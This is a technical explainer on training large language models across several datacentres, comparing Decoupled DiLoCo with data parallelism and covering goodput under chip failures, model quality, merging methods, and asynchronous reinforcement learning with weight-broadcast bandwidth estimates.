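A learner that is new or has been absent for a long time needs a complete copy of the model. It connects to the syncer, waits for the next fragment and records its time stamp. It then requests the weights and running statistics from a healthy learner, which keeps training until it has received the update with the same time stamp and then sends the copy. Meanwhile, the joining learner stores all the later fragments from the syncer. Once it has the copy, it applies the stored fragments in order and starts training.

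A returning learner has to copy three numbers for every weight, and the rest of the run must wait if the copy takes longer than one merge cycle. Avoiding that wait can require a much faster link than training itself. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model with 5-second steps and 100 steps between merges, 8 Gb/s was enough for the compressed outer gradients. A full copy at 16 bits per number is 48 terabits, which would take 100 minutes at that speed. Finishing within the 500-second cycle would take 96 Gb/s. A developer could avoid needing the faster link by running several learners at each site, since a returning learner could then usually copy from another at the same site over the local network.

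### Goodput when chips keep failing

Douillard and colleagues simulated runs in which each chip failed once a year on average. They compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism, both with and without elasticity in the data-parallel runs. Without elasticity, any failure stops the whole run until the chips are working again. With elasticity, the run pauses for tens of seconds to drop the affected block of chips, then continues on the rest.

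| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, no elasticity | Data parallelism, elastic | Two learners | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares its 88% goodput on 1.2 million chips with the 27% achieved without elasticity. The 58% achieved with elasticity is a fairer comparison, since Google already used elasticity to train Gemini 2.5. The gain is still large because a failure pauses only one learner, so eight learners with 1.2 million chips between them achieve the same goodput as a single elastic system with 150,000.

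The results depend heavily on the assumed failure rate, though. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year (every 8,760 hours), about six times the rate that Meta now reports for Prometheus. A million GPUs as reliable as Meta's would therefore be interrupted about as often as 160,000 of the simulated chips. The closest match is the row for 150,000 chips, where eight learners raise goodput only from 88% to 98%. Slower recovery would widen the gap again, since the simulation assumes pauses of tens of seconds, while Meta's stalls lasted three minutes even after its improvements.

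A site can run more than one learner. At 1.2 million chips, a developer with two sites would get 70% goodput with one learner per site and 88% with four per site. Dividing the chips further can make the model slightly worse, as Douillard and colleagues found with 16 learners.

The simulated failures also hit chips at random, whereas a power cut or a severed cable can shut down an entire site. Google did test the loss and return of whole learners, and training continued. But if half the learners share a site, losing that site halves the data used in each merge until they return. The simulation doesn't measure how long a run can tolerate this reduction.

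### Borrowed chips

A system that tolerates the loss of learners can also accept extra ones, so a developer could, for example, borrow chips that are idle at night and return them in the morning. Google tested the idea on a model with two billion weights, using four permanent learners and between one and twelve temporary ones. Every run used the same total amount of computing, and the borrowed chips were available for half of it.

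In the ideal case, half of the work proceeds at normal speed and the other half speeds up in proportion to the extra chips:

relative training time = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + share of extra chips)

| Extra chips while available | Ideal time | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

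Decoupled DiLoCo matched the ideal almost exactly, with little change in the model's scores. Data parallelism became slower unless the number of chips more than doubled. Each time chips joined, training had to stop while the current model was sent to them, and every later step required exchanging gradients with them over links with no reserved bandwidth. Fast dedicated links would reduce the slowdown, but borrowed chips seldom have them, so the comparison is reasonable here.

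### Chips of different generations

Developers rarely receive new chips at every site at once, so a run across sites may have to mix old and new chips. In synchronous training, a developer can partly compensate by giving slower chips a smaller share of the batch. This works for steady differences in speed but not for sudden slowdowns.

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo with four learners on one generation of its TPUs and four on another. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation. They trained a model with two billion weights under three merging rules.

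| When the syncer merges | Goodput | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| After one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one reports, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The middle row shows that high goodput does not guarantee a good model. Every chip was busy, but the syncer usually merged the work of a single learner, and the model was much worse. The grace window recovered nearly all of the lost quality without making any learner wait. The run used only 26 billion tokens, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the 11-point drop on image tests is too large to dismiss.

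### What the sites still have to coordinate

Even learners that never wait for one another need a common plan for the training data. Meta requires each run to use every batch exactly once, so its system records each copy's position in the data at every step, and a copy that fails resumes from its recorded position. A copy that fails unusually often can still have data left when the others have finished. Decoupled DiLoCo also gives each learner its own share of the data, so if a site drops out for good, the developer has to reassign that site's remaining data or train without it.

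The checkpoints used to restart the whole run also need coordination. If every learner saved its state on reaching step 1,000, one learner's copy might include a merge that the syncer's copy did not. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer instead saves its own state and attaches a marker to its next messages. Each learner saves its state when the marker arrives, and the syncer also stores any reports that were in transit. Offline learners don't delay the checkpoint, because they can later copy their state from another learner.

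Keeping software versions the same is slower work. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes an update to firmware, the software built into hardware, that moved through a cluster zone by zone. The update halted automatically after six days because too many machines had restarted badly, though those machines turned out to have been stuck before the update reached them. The rollout took another nine days to finish, so different parts of the cluster ran different versions for about two weeks. More sites would probably make such periods longer.

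Decoupled DiLoCo can work with mixed versions as well as mixed chips, but mixed versions make faulty machines harder to find. Some chips produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion weights had suddenly jumped above ten million. Meta looks for faulty machines by running identical training on many machines and comparing the results, which requires every machine to do exactly the same operations. A quorum doesn't catch these errors, because it only protects a run against missing updates.

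Tolerating failures also makes a run harder to stop. In strictly synchronous training, switching off one site stops the run, because the others can't complete the next step without it. With Decoupled DiLoCo, or with Meta's method of removing failed copies, the remaining sites treat the switched-off site as failed and carry on, so a decision to stop must reach every site.

A site that has lost its connection is the hardest to stop. In the published Decoupled DiLoCo algorithm, a learner trains until the step count it receives from the syncer reaches the planned total. If the link breaks, the count stops rising and the learner keeps training. A developer could make learners stop after a set time without contact. A short limit would make the run easier to stop, but it would also idle the site during ordinary network failures, when it could otherwise have kept training.

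## Whether the model comes out as good

Synchronous training across sites affects how long a run takes, but not the quality of the model. Apart from rounding, each update is the same as a single site would make from the same batch, even when a synchronous pipeline is split across sites.

The equivalence holds only if the batches are the same. A developer changes the training by enlarging the batches to make exchanges rarer, or by continuing with fewer chips after a failure. The second change seems harmless. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights by ordinary data parallelism and simulated frequent failures, each of which temporarily shrank the batch. The average score on text tests was 69.7 with the failures and 70.1 without them, and the average on image tests was 59.4 with them and 58.7 without.

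Low-communication training produces a different model from standard training even if every batch is the same, because the sites' weights drift apart between merges. Theory can't yet predict how much this matters for a large language model, so researchers have to train models both ways and compare them.

### How the gap changes with model size

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic comparison of data parallelism and DiLoCo. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights using each method, running DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight copies of the model. The copies merged every 30 steps, and models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, about 20 per weight. They tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method, so neither had to use settings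 that suited the other. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion weights, using settings extrapolated from the smaller ones.

The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss on unseen text was above or below that of data parallelism. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better.

| Weights | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
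| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Training with more copies of the model makes the result worse, but less so for larger models. With two copies, DiLoCo starts to produce better models than data parallelism at a size somewhere between 1.3 and 2.4 billion weights.

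The outer step also lowers the loss at a single site, as the results for one copy show, so a lower loss in a split run does not mean that splitting improves the model. The effect of splitting is the difference between one copy and several. At 10 billion weights, the loss was 2.086 with one copy, 2.086 with two and 2.096 with four, so using two copies made no measurable difference and using four raised the loss by about 0.5%.

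Differences this small depend on the settings. Charles and colleagues extrapolated the learning rate and batch size to larger models in two ways. The single-copy model with 10 billion weights reached a loss of 2.103 with one method and 2.086 with the other. This 0.8% difference is about four times DiLoCo's advantage over data parallelism at that size.

For the same reason, the scaling laws themselves are less informative than the measurements. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the smaller models for each method, where *N* is the number of weights:

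loss with data parallelism = 18.129 × *N*^(−0.0953)

loss with four copies = 19.762 × *N*^(−0.0992)

The loss curve for DiLoCo with four copies falls faster than the curve for data parallelism, and the two cross at roughly 4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, the curves predict losses of about 2.01 for four copies and 2.02 for data parallelism, but the models reached 2.096 and 2.090. Four copies were still 0.3% worse, and the gap had not narrowed since 2.4 billion weights. The predictions were off by 3% to 4%, which is small for an extrapolation but more than ten times the difference between the methods. Claims that DiLoCo will keep gaining on data parallelism as models grow are well supported up to a few billion weights and doubtful beyond that.

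The measurements agree with work by others. In the gossip experiments of Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, the gap in perplexity between DiLoCo and synchronous training is equivalent to 1.6% of the loss. Charles and colleagues found a gap of 1.3% with eight copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, which they merged more often.

### Longer intervals, larger batches and more data

Charles and colleagues also tried sync intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Merging at every step gave the worst results, which shows that DiLoCo differs from data parallelism even at an interval of one, because it still applies the outer momentum. From 5 steps upwards, the loss rose slowly with the interval, and rose less in larger models.

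DiLoCo also handles large batches better than data parallelism does. When Charles and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the batch size, data parallelism became much worse, while DiLoCo with one copy hardly changed. Their formulas predict that the best batch size for a model with 10 billion weights is about three times the data-parallel size with two copies and about four times with four. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once. They also mean fewer steps for the same amount of data, so the largest runs cut total communication more than a hundredfold with an interval of only 30 steps. If this tolerance persists in much larger models, it would ease the limit that the critical batch size places on very large clusters. However, a single site could get much of the benefit by adding the outer step to its own training.

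Most of these models trained on only 20 tokens per weight. Charles and colleagues therefore repeated some runs with 4 and 16 times as much data and up to four copies, without searching for new settings, and the comparison came out much the same. In later tests at Google, Douillard and colleagues used eight learners to train a model with 2 billion weights on up to 1.3 trillion tokens, or 650 per weight. At 26 billion tokens, their method was 0.7 points behind data parallelism on text tests and 0.6 behind on image tests. At 1.3 trillion, it was 0.4 points ahead on text and 1.5 ahead on images.

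### What eight copies cost, and ten thousand

A gap of 1% in loss sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly with scale that closing such a gap takes a lot of computing. If a developer trains on 20 tokens per weight, the computing needed grows with the square of *N*. The curve for data parallelism then gives

extra computing factor ≈ (loss with several copies ÷ loss with one copy)^21

For eight copies, the factor is about 2.3 at 35 million weights, 1.5 at 550 million and 1.4 at 2.4 billion. For four copies at 10 billion weights, it is 1.1. These figures could be too low for large models. In the formula, the loss can fall towards zero, but real text is partly unpredictable, so the actual loss must level off above zero. Near that level, closing a gap of the same size takes more computing.

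Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reads the same data as showing that going from one to eight copies costs about 1.5 times the computing. It then extrapolates to 10,000 copies and arrives at a factor of 6, which it calls naive. The arithmetic appears to assume that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. Ten thousand is about 8 multiplied by itself 4.4 times, and

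1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted jointly to model size and number of copies gives a slightly higher penalty, 1.6 for eight copies and almost 9 for 10,000. Nobody has tested anything near 10,000 copies, so both estimates for that number extrapolate more than a thousandfold from eight copies.

They matter for volunteer projects, where every participant may hold a copy. For a company with a few large sites, the number of copies depends on how it groups its chips, not on how many it has. A site with 100,000 GPUs can run them synchronously as one copy, so a run over four such sites has four copies. The extrapolation also doesn't account for model size. The joint formula applies the same percentage penalty to small and large models, but the measured penalty for eight copies fell from 3.9% to 1.1% as the models grew. For two to four sites and a large model, the direct measurements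 at 10 billion weights are a much better guide, and they suggest a factor between 1 and about 1.1.

### Scores on benchmarks

Loss is a sensitive measure, but people care about what a model can do. Douillard and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism on seven text tests, mostly of reading and common sense, and seven image tests. The models were variants of Google's Gemma 4, and DiLoCo used eight learners throughout. The table gives average scores from runs without simulated failures.

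| Model | Training tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, DiLoCo | Images, data parallelism | Images, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion weights | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Dense, 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

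The text scores are about equal. On images, DiLoCo scored lower in all three of the shorter dense runs. The largest gap was 2.1 points, at 5 billion weights, where it scored about four points lower both on describing photographs and on reading text in pictures. There was no gap in the model of the same size trained on a trillion tokens. Single runs vary by up to a point or so, judging by the data-parallel model with simulated failures. The 2.1-point gap is therefore probably real, but it seems to be limited to short training runs.

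The mixture-of-experts result was harder to predict. Training such a model usually includes a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. With DiLoCo, each learner can balance only its own tokens, so the learners could have ended up relying on different experts. Apparently they did not, or not enough to matter. A second mixture-of-experts model, with 3.8 billion active weights, also scored about the same under both methods. These tests are important because most leading models now use mixture-of-experts, but both models tested are small.

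In runs of the 2-billion-weight model on 26 billion tokens, dividing the chips among 16 learners instead of 8 lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6 but left the average text score unchanged.

Compression also reduces the model's quality. With simulated failures, sending outer gradients in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, though the image average fell by about two points. Sending them in 2 bits raised the loss by 32% and made the model nearly useless. SparseLoCo, which uses error feedback, did work with 2-bit messages, so the compression method matters as much as the number of bits.

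### Tests over real distances

Nearly all these comparisons simulate separate sites inside one datacentre. That is a reasonable way to measure quality, because the mathematics does not depend on how far the messages travel. A test over real distances mainly shows that the system works and how fast it runs.

Google has trained a model of 12 billion weights across several datacentres. According to Douillard, the eight learners were spread over four regions of the United States (the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains) and connected by links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, a speed that existing connections between datacentres can usually provide. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one place, and more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same links.

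Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with data parallelism is lopsided, since they didn't try to reserve more than the minimum bandwidth, as a company planning a large synchronous run would. The run also provides no evidence on quality. Google's announcement reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism alongside its account of the four-region run, but those scores are for the Gemma models, not the 12-billion-weight model trained in that run.

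A company called Core Automation appears to have gone further in November 2026. By a second-hand account, it trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion weights on two clusters 9,000 miles (about 14,500 km) apart, joined by a 25 Gb/s link. The model reportedly scored about 1% lower in bits per byte than one trained in the standard way. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text. It is proportional to the loss on a given text, so lower is better.

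If the account is right, this is the most direct evidence so far that two very distant sites can produce a good model together. The size of the advantage calls for some caution, because it is about five times what Charles and colleagues found with two copies at 10 billion weights, and splitting a run gives no reason to expect any advantage. The outer step could account for part of it, and a poorly tuned comparison run for the rest. The result is therefore better evidence that distance did no harm than that it helped.

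### A collapse after fine-tuning

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on conversations, instructions and worked problems before releasing it, and a flaw that hardly shows in the loss could matter at that stage. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a case where one did in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They used eight GPUs to train the standard model, with about 550 million weights, from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. With DiLoCo, each GPU trained its own copy of the model, and the GPUs merged their copies every 100 steps during pre-training and every 30 steps during fine-tuning.

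After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, against 0.207 for the standard model. The gap widened after fine-tuning. The standard model correctly answered 43.6% of a set of easy science questions and 33.0% of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The DiLoCo model scored 24.0% and 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve, since most questions on both tests offer four answers.

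Acker and colleagues also fine-tuned the DiLoCo pre-trained model with ordinary data parallelism. It did no better, scoring 24.7% and 24.5%. They conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model in a way that later training could not repair. They hypothesise that the copies come to represent meaning differently while they train alone, and that averaging them produces a model that still predicts text well but is internally incoherent.

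A simpler explanation is that this DiLoCo run went badly from the start. Its pre-training loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the standard model's. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 with the same number of copies and almost the same model size, and Sarfi and colleagues found 0.07 at a similar size. Acker and colleagues nevertheless describe their larger gap as in line with earlier scaling studies. The longer interval may explain some of the excess, though intervals up to 300 steps made no dramatic difference in Charles and colleagues' study. The optimiser may also contribute, because Nanochat updates part of the model with Muon, while Acker and colleagues based their DiLoCo settings on a study that used only AdamW.

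Douillard and colleagues respond directly to the nanochat study. They fine-tuned all their models with 5 billion weights, pre-trained on a trillion tokens, in the same way.

| Test | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
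| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

There is no sign of a collapse. They think fine-tuning does not close a gap left by pre-training, so DiLoCo has to match data parallelism before fine-tuning begins. This interpretation is consistent with both studies.

Both DiLoCo models were about three points worse on MMLU-Pro but better at mathematics, by 5 and 12 points. The two models differ by almost seven points in mathematics, so one run of each kind can't show whether the smaller differences are real. The comparison is also limited because the fine-tuning was a light version of Google's usual recipe. The nanochat result is best taken as a warning that a badly tuned DiLoCo run can fail even when its loss curve is smooth. A developer would be wise to fine-tune intermediate versions of the model during a long run instead of relying on the loss alone.

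### Merging as the weak point

If the copies train well on their own, any loss of quality must come from how far they drift apart or from how the sites combine them. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) focus on the second cause in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* They point out that DiLoCo's merge closely resembles the common practice of combining several models fine-tuned from the same original for different tasks. Simple averaging tends to work poorly there because the models have changed the same weights in conflicting ways, and the conflict grows with the number of models and with how long each has trained. DiLoCo likewise gets worse with more copies and longer intervals between merges.

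Horoi and colleagues therefore tried five merging methods from that field in place of DiLoCo's plain average, with eight copies and 30 steps between merges. Two of the methods discard part of each copy's changes to avoid conflicts. Both worked best when they discarded the least, which suggests that discarding changes didn't help.

A method called Iso-C worked much better. It splits the combined change to a table of the model's weights into independent directions, some much stronger than others. It keeps the directions but sets the strength of each to the average of the original strengths, so that a few no longer dominate. Even without outer momentum, Iso-C beat ordinary DiLoCo with momentum. Horoi and colleagues then added momentum to Iso-C and called the result IsoLoCo. It beat DiLoCo at every number of copies they tried, up to 128, and its lead grew with the number of copies.

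Douillard and colleagues at Google also tested Iso-C and found it worse than plain averaging. They suggest that such methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time on different kinds of data, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo merges some part of the model at almost every step. But the merging rule did matter in their tests. Averaging lengths and directions separately, as Decoupled DiLoCo does, raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6 with 16 learners and from 34.2 to 37.6 with eight, compared with plain averaging.

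The problem is less serious for a company with a few sites than the worst results suggest. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch fixed as they added copies. Their smallest models, with 178 million weights, used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so with 128 copies each one would process just two sequences of text per step. Two or four large sites would never have to split a batch that finely. The remedies also have drawbacks. A faster version of IsoLoCo shortened training by about 15% compared with the exact version but raised the loss by about 0.45%, which is more than the gap between four copies and data parallelism in the largest test by Charles and colleagues.

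### How far the tests are from the largest runs

Counting six operations per active weight for each token, Charles and colleagues used about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train their model with 10 billion weights. Google's model with 5 billion weights took more, 3 × 10²², because it trained on a trillion tokens. The comparison using the 5-billion-weight model is the largest with full published results in which the same model was trained both ways.

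Low-communication projects have trained larger models, including INTELLECT-1 (about 6 × 10²² operations) and Covenant-72B (about 4.8 × 10²³). Neither has a matching model trained at a single site, so their quality can only be judged against different models trained on different data. Epoch AI's general capability index puts INTELLECT-1 at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that used a similar amount of computing. This suggests that the method did not waste much computing, though differences in training data could easily hide a loss of 10% or 20%.

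In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. That puts the leading models at around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 20,000 times as many as in Google's comparison. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used in leading runs grows fivefold each year. If that continued through 2026, leading runs now use about 100,000 times as much computing as Google's comparison.

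Charles and colleagues' own models span a range almost as wide, with the largest taking roughly 80,000 times as much computing as the smallest. Over that range the penalty for two copies disappeared and the penalty for four fell from 2% to 0.3%, so a sudden failure at larger scale seems unlikely. But the levelling off between 2.4 and 10 billion weights means a small penalty could persist, and even a few per cent of the computing in a leading run is worth a great deal of money. A developer could test this with a pair of models at a hundredth of the final scale, which would still be a comparison about a thousand times larger than Google's. The biggest companies may already have made such comparisons without publishing them.

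## Reinforcement learning across sites

The comparisons so far concern pre-training, in which all copies of the model have to share what they learn. Developers then train leading models with reinforcement learning, which is much easier to spread over several sites. In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

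Reinforcement learning involves generating attempts and updating the weights. Updating the weights requires gradient exchange, as in pre-training, so developers usually do it at one site. Generating attempts only requires running the model, and no attempt depends on any other, so the sites that do it exchange no gradients. They send finished attempts to the training site and receive new weights in return. A batch of 4,096 attempts with 10,000 tokens each takes up about 160 megabytes at 4 bytes per token, while the gradient of a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes.

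The machines that generate attempts can also be modest. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes training a model with 8.3 billion weights on attempts from 14 Macs in four countries, with a single GPU doing the updates. The share of biomedical questions the model answered correctly rose from 29% to 63%.

Developers disagree about how much of the computing goes into generation. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, a third of the computing needed to train on it. But a model generates tokens one at a time, and the chips often sit idle while they read the weights from memory for each one. For this reason, Epoch AI expects generation to take more GPU-hours than updating. Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, calls this a myth that comes from badly optimised software. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says generation should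 need only a third as many GPUs as training. Chips can approach that ratio by working on many attempts at once, because they can then read the weights once for all of them. The ratio also depends on how many attempts are useful. If a developer discards three-quarters of them, even perfectly efficient generation takes a third more computing than training.

### One round of asynchronous training

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer waits until every attempt in a batch is finished, and the chips that generate the attempts then wait for the new weights. Asynchronous reinforcement learning keeps both running.

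Suppose a site has version 10 of the weights. It generates a group of attempts at the same task, say 16, and records the probability it gave to each token. A checker then scores each attempt, for example by running tests on a program, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

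If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

When the attempts reach the training site, the trainer may already be at version 13. It computes a gradient and updates the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The training site then broadcasts the new weights, version 14, and the generating sites load them and continue.

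The attempts in this example are three updates old when the trainer uses them. This delay is called staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what builds up during generation and what builds up while finished attempts wait. If a site generates a quarter of an attempt with each of model versions 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the trainer uses it at version 16, its tokens are 4.5 updates old on average, with 1.5 from generation and 3 from waiting.

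### How old the attempts can be

According to Epoch AI, attempts often come from weights two to five steps old. Prime Intellect tested such delays on a model with 1.5 billion weights before its own distributed run, which *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes. Rewards rose as fast with delays of up to four steps as with none. Li and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights and found that longer delays slowed early learning, most clearly when they allowed attempts up to eight updates old.

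Developers correct for staleness by comparing the probabilities of each token under the old and the current weights:

ratio = probability under the current weights ÷ probability when generated

If a token had a probability of 0.2 when a site generated it and would now have 0.3, its ratio is 1.5, so it counts 1.5 times as much. Large ratios can make training unstable. GRPO therefore stops reinforcing a token from a successful attempt once its ratio passes a limit, often 1.2. It has no upper limit for failed attempts, where a ratio of 100 can cause a very large update. Jaghouar and colleagues found this to be a major cause of instability and added a limit of 4 for failed attempts.

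According to *COPC* (2026), ratios correct only part of the problem, because estimates of how much each token helped also depend on what the old weights generated next. Correcting both made training more stable on mathematics and search tasks, with steps 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous training.

Staleness also limits the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models with up to 8 billion weights trained with ordinary GRPO, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between broadcasts. Broadcasting every 16 updates instead of every 4 would therefore require about a quarter of the learning rate. If the reduction is too small, the run still collapses, but later. Among runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse,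 so a long period of rising rewards does not prove that a run is stable.

### Broadcasting a trillion weights

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte in 8-bit form, or 8 terabits. At 10 Gb/s, sending it to one site takes

8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 Gb/s = 800 seconds

or more than 13 minutes. At 1 Tb/s it takes 8 seconds. The slower link would probably work, but the delay makes attempts staler. If the trainer finishes an update every 5 to 15 minutes, the transfer alone adds about one to three updates of staleness.

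Most of this traffic is unnecessary, because few weights change between broadcasts. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights stayed exactly the same in the 16-bit form used to run the model, even though nearly all had a non-zero gradient.

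Rounding leaves most of the 16-bit weights unchanged after a training step. The trainer keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, but the 16-bit version changes only if the weight moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Reinforcement learning uses very small learning rates, so a typical step moves a weight by only about 0.000003. It would take around 13 such steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. Across eight steps, more than 98% of the 16-bit weights were still unchanged.

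The training site can therefore send only the new values and their positions. If 1% of a trillion weights change, it sends 10 billion values. Each takes one byte for the value and about one more for the distance from the previous changed weight, so the total is about 20 gigabytes. An 8-bit format rounds more coarsely, so the true share of changed weights may be smaller.

| What the training site sends | Size | Time at 10 Gb/s | Time at 1 Tb/s |
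|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, to one site | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 8 s |
| All weights, separately to four sites | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 32 s |
| Changed weights, to one site | 20 GB | 16 s | 0.16 s |
| Changed weights, separately to four sites | 80 GB | 64 s | 0.64 s |

The training site can upload the data once to a storage service or relay servers, from which all the sites download it, instead of sending each site a separate copy. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) describes relays that forward data before they have received all of it, while the sites keep generating.

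The estimate of 20 gigabytes agrees well with practice. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other developers, reports in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* that its average update was 20.3 gibibytes for a 1,024-gibibyte model. It also sends the full weights occasionally, which reduces the saving to 94% over 50 steps, about what two full copies and 48 partial updates would give.

These updates lose no information, unlike the compressed outer gradients in low-communication training, so each generating site reconstructs the new weights exactly. Delivering 20 gigabytes every five minutes takes about 0.5 Gb/s per site on average. The earlier example of synchronous pre-training with a trillion weights needed 3.2 Tb/s, about 6,000 times as much.

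### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect demonstrated this division of labour in 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-weight model. It started from QwQ-32B, an open model already trained with reinforcement learning, and used 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. A trusted cluster updated the weights, relay servers distributed them, and volunteers' machines generated the attempts. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

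In each round, the volunteers produced 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. If all the attempts at a task earned the same reward, the system discarded them and requested more. Generation used about 4.5 times as much computing as training.

Prime Intellect broadcast all the weights every time, including unchanged ones. Sending the 62 gigabytes to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mb/s. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take almost four hours. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked attempts had arrived for a batch. The total of 43 minutes is about two training rounds of 21 minutes each, so using attempts generated with weights two rounds old kept the training GPUs almost constantly busy.

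Each round contained eight updates, so a two-round delay meant the attempts were about 16 updates old when the trainer began using them. The trainer calculated its ratios from the weights at the start of the round rather than the weights that had generated the attempts, so the ratios didn't correct for the broadcast delay. A very low learning rate probably helped to keep the staleness manageable.

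The finished model was only slightly better than the original. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to QwQ-32B's earlier training. They did not train a matching model at one site, so INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works but weak evidence of how distributed training affects quality. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at one site on 512 GPUs.

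### Composer 2

The largest multi-site reinforcement learning run found with published details from 2026 trained Composer 2, Cursor's programming model. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. One cluster made all the weight updates, while Fireworks AI generated attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Cassano counts four clusters in total. Cursor spread the work partly because large single clusters are hard to find. When customer demand was low, it also borrowed GPUs that normally served its customers.

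After every training step, the training cluster uploaded the changed weights to cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. Cursor puts the size of an update at a few gigabytes, but Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI told Sequoia Capital that it might be 20 times smaller than the full one-terabyte model, or about 50 gigabytes.

Delivery usually took less than a minute, followed by a pause of perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. With steps of 5 to 15 minutes, that pause takes up 3% to 10% of generating time, so it matters more than the bandwidth. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* advertises a six-second pause.

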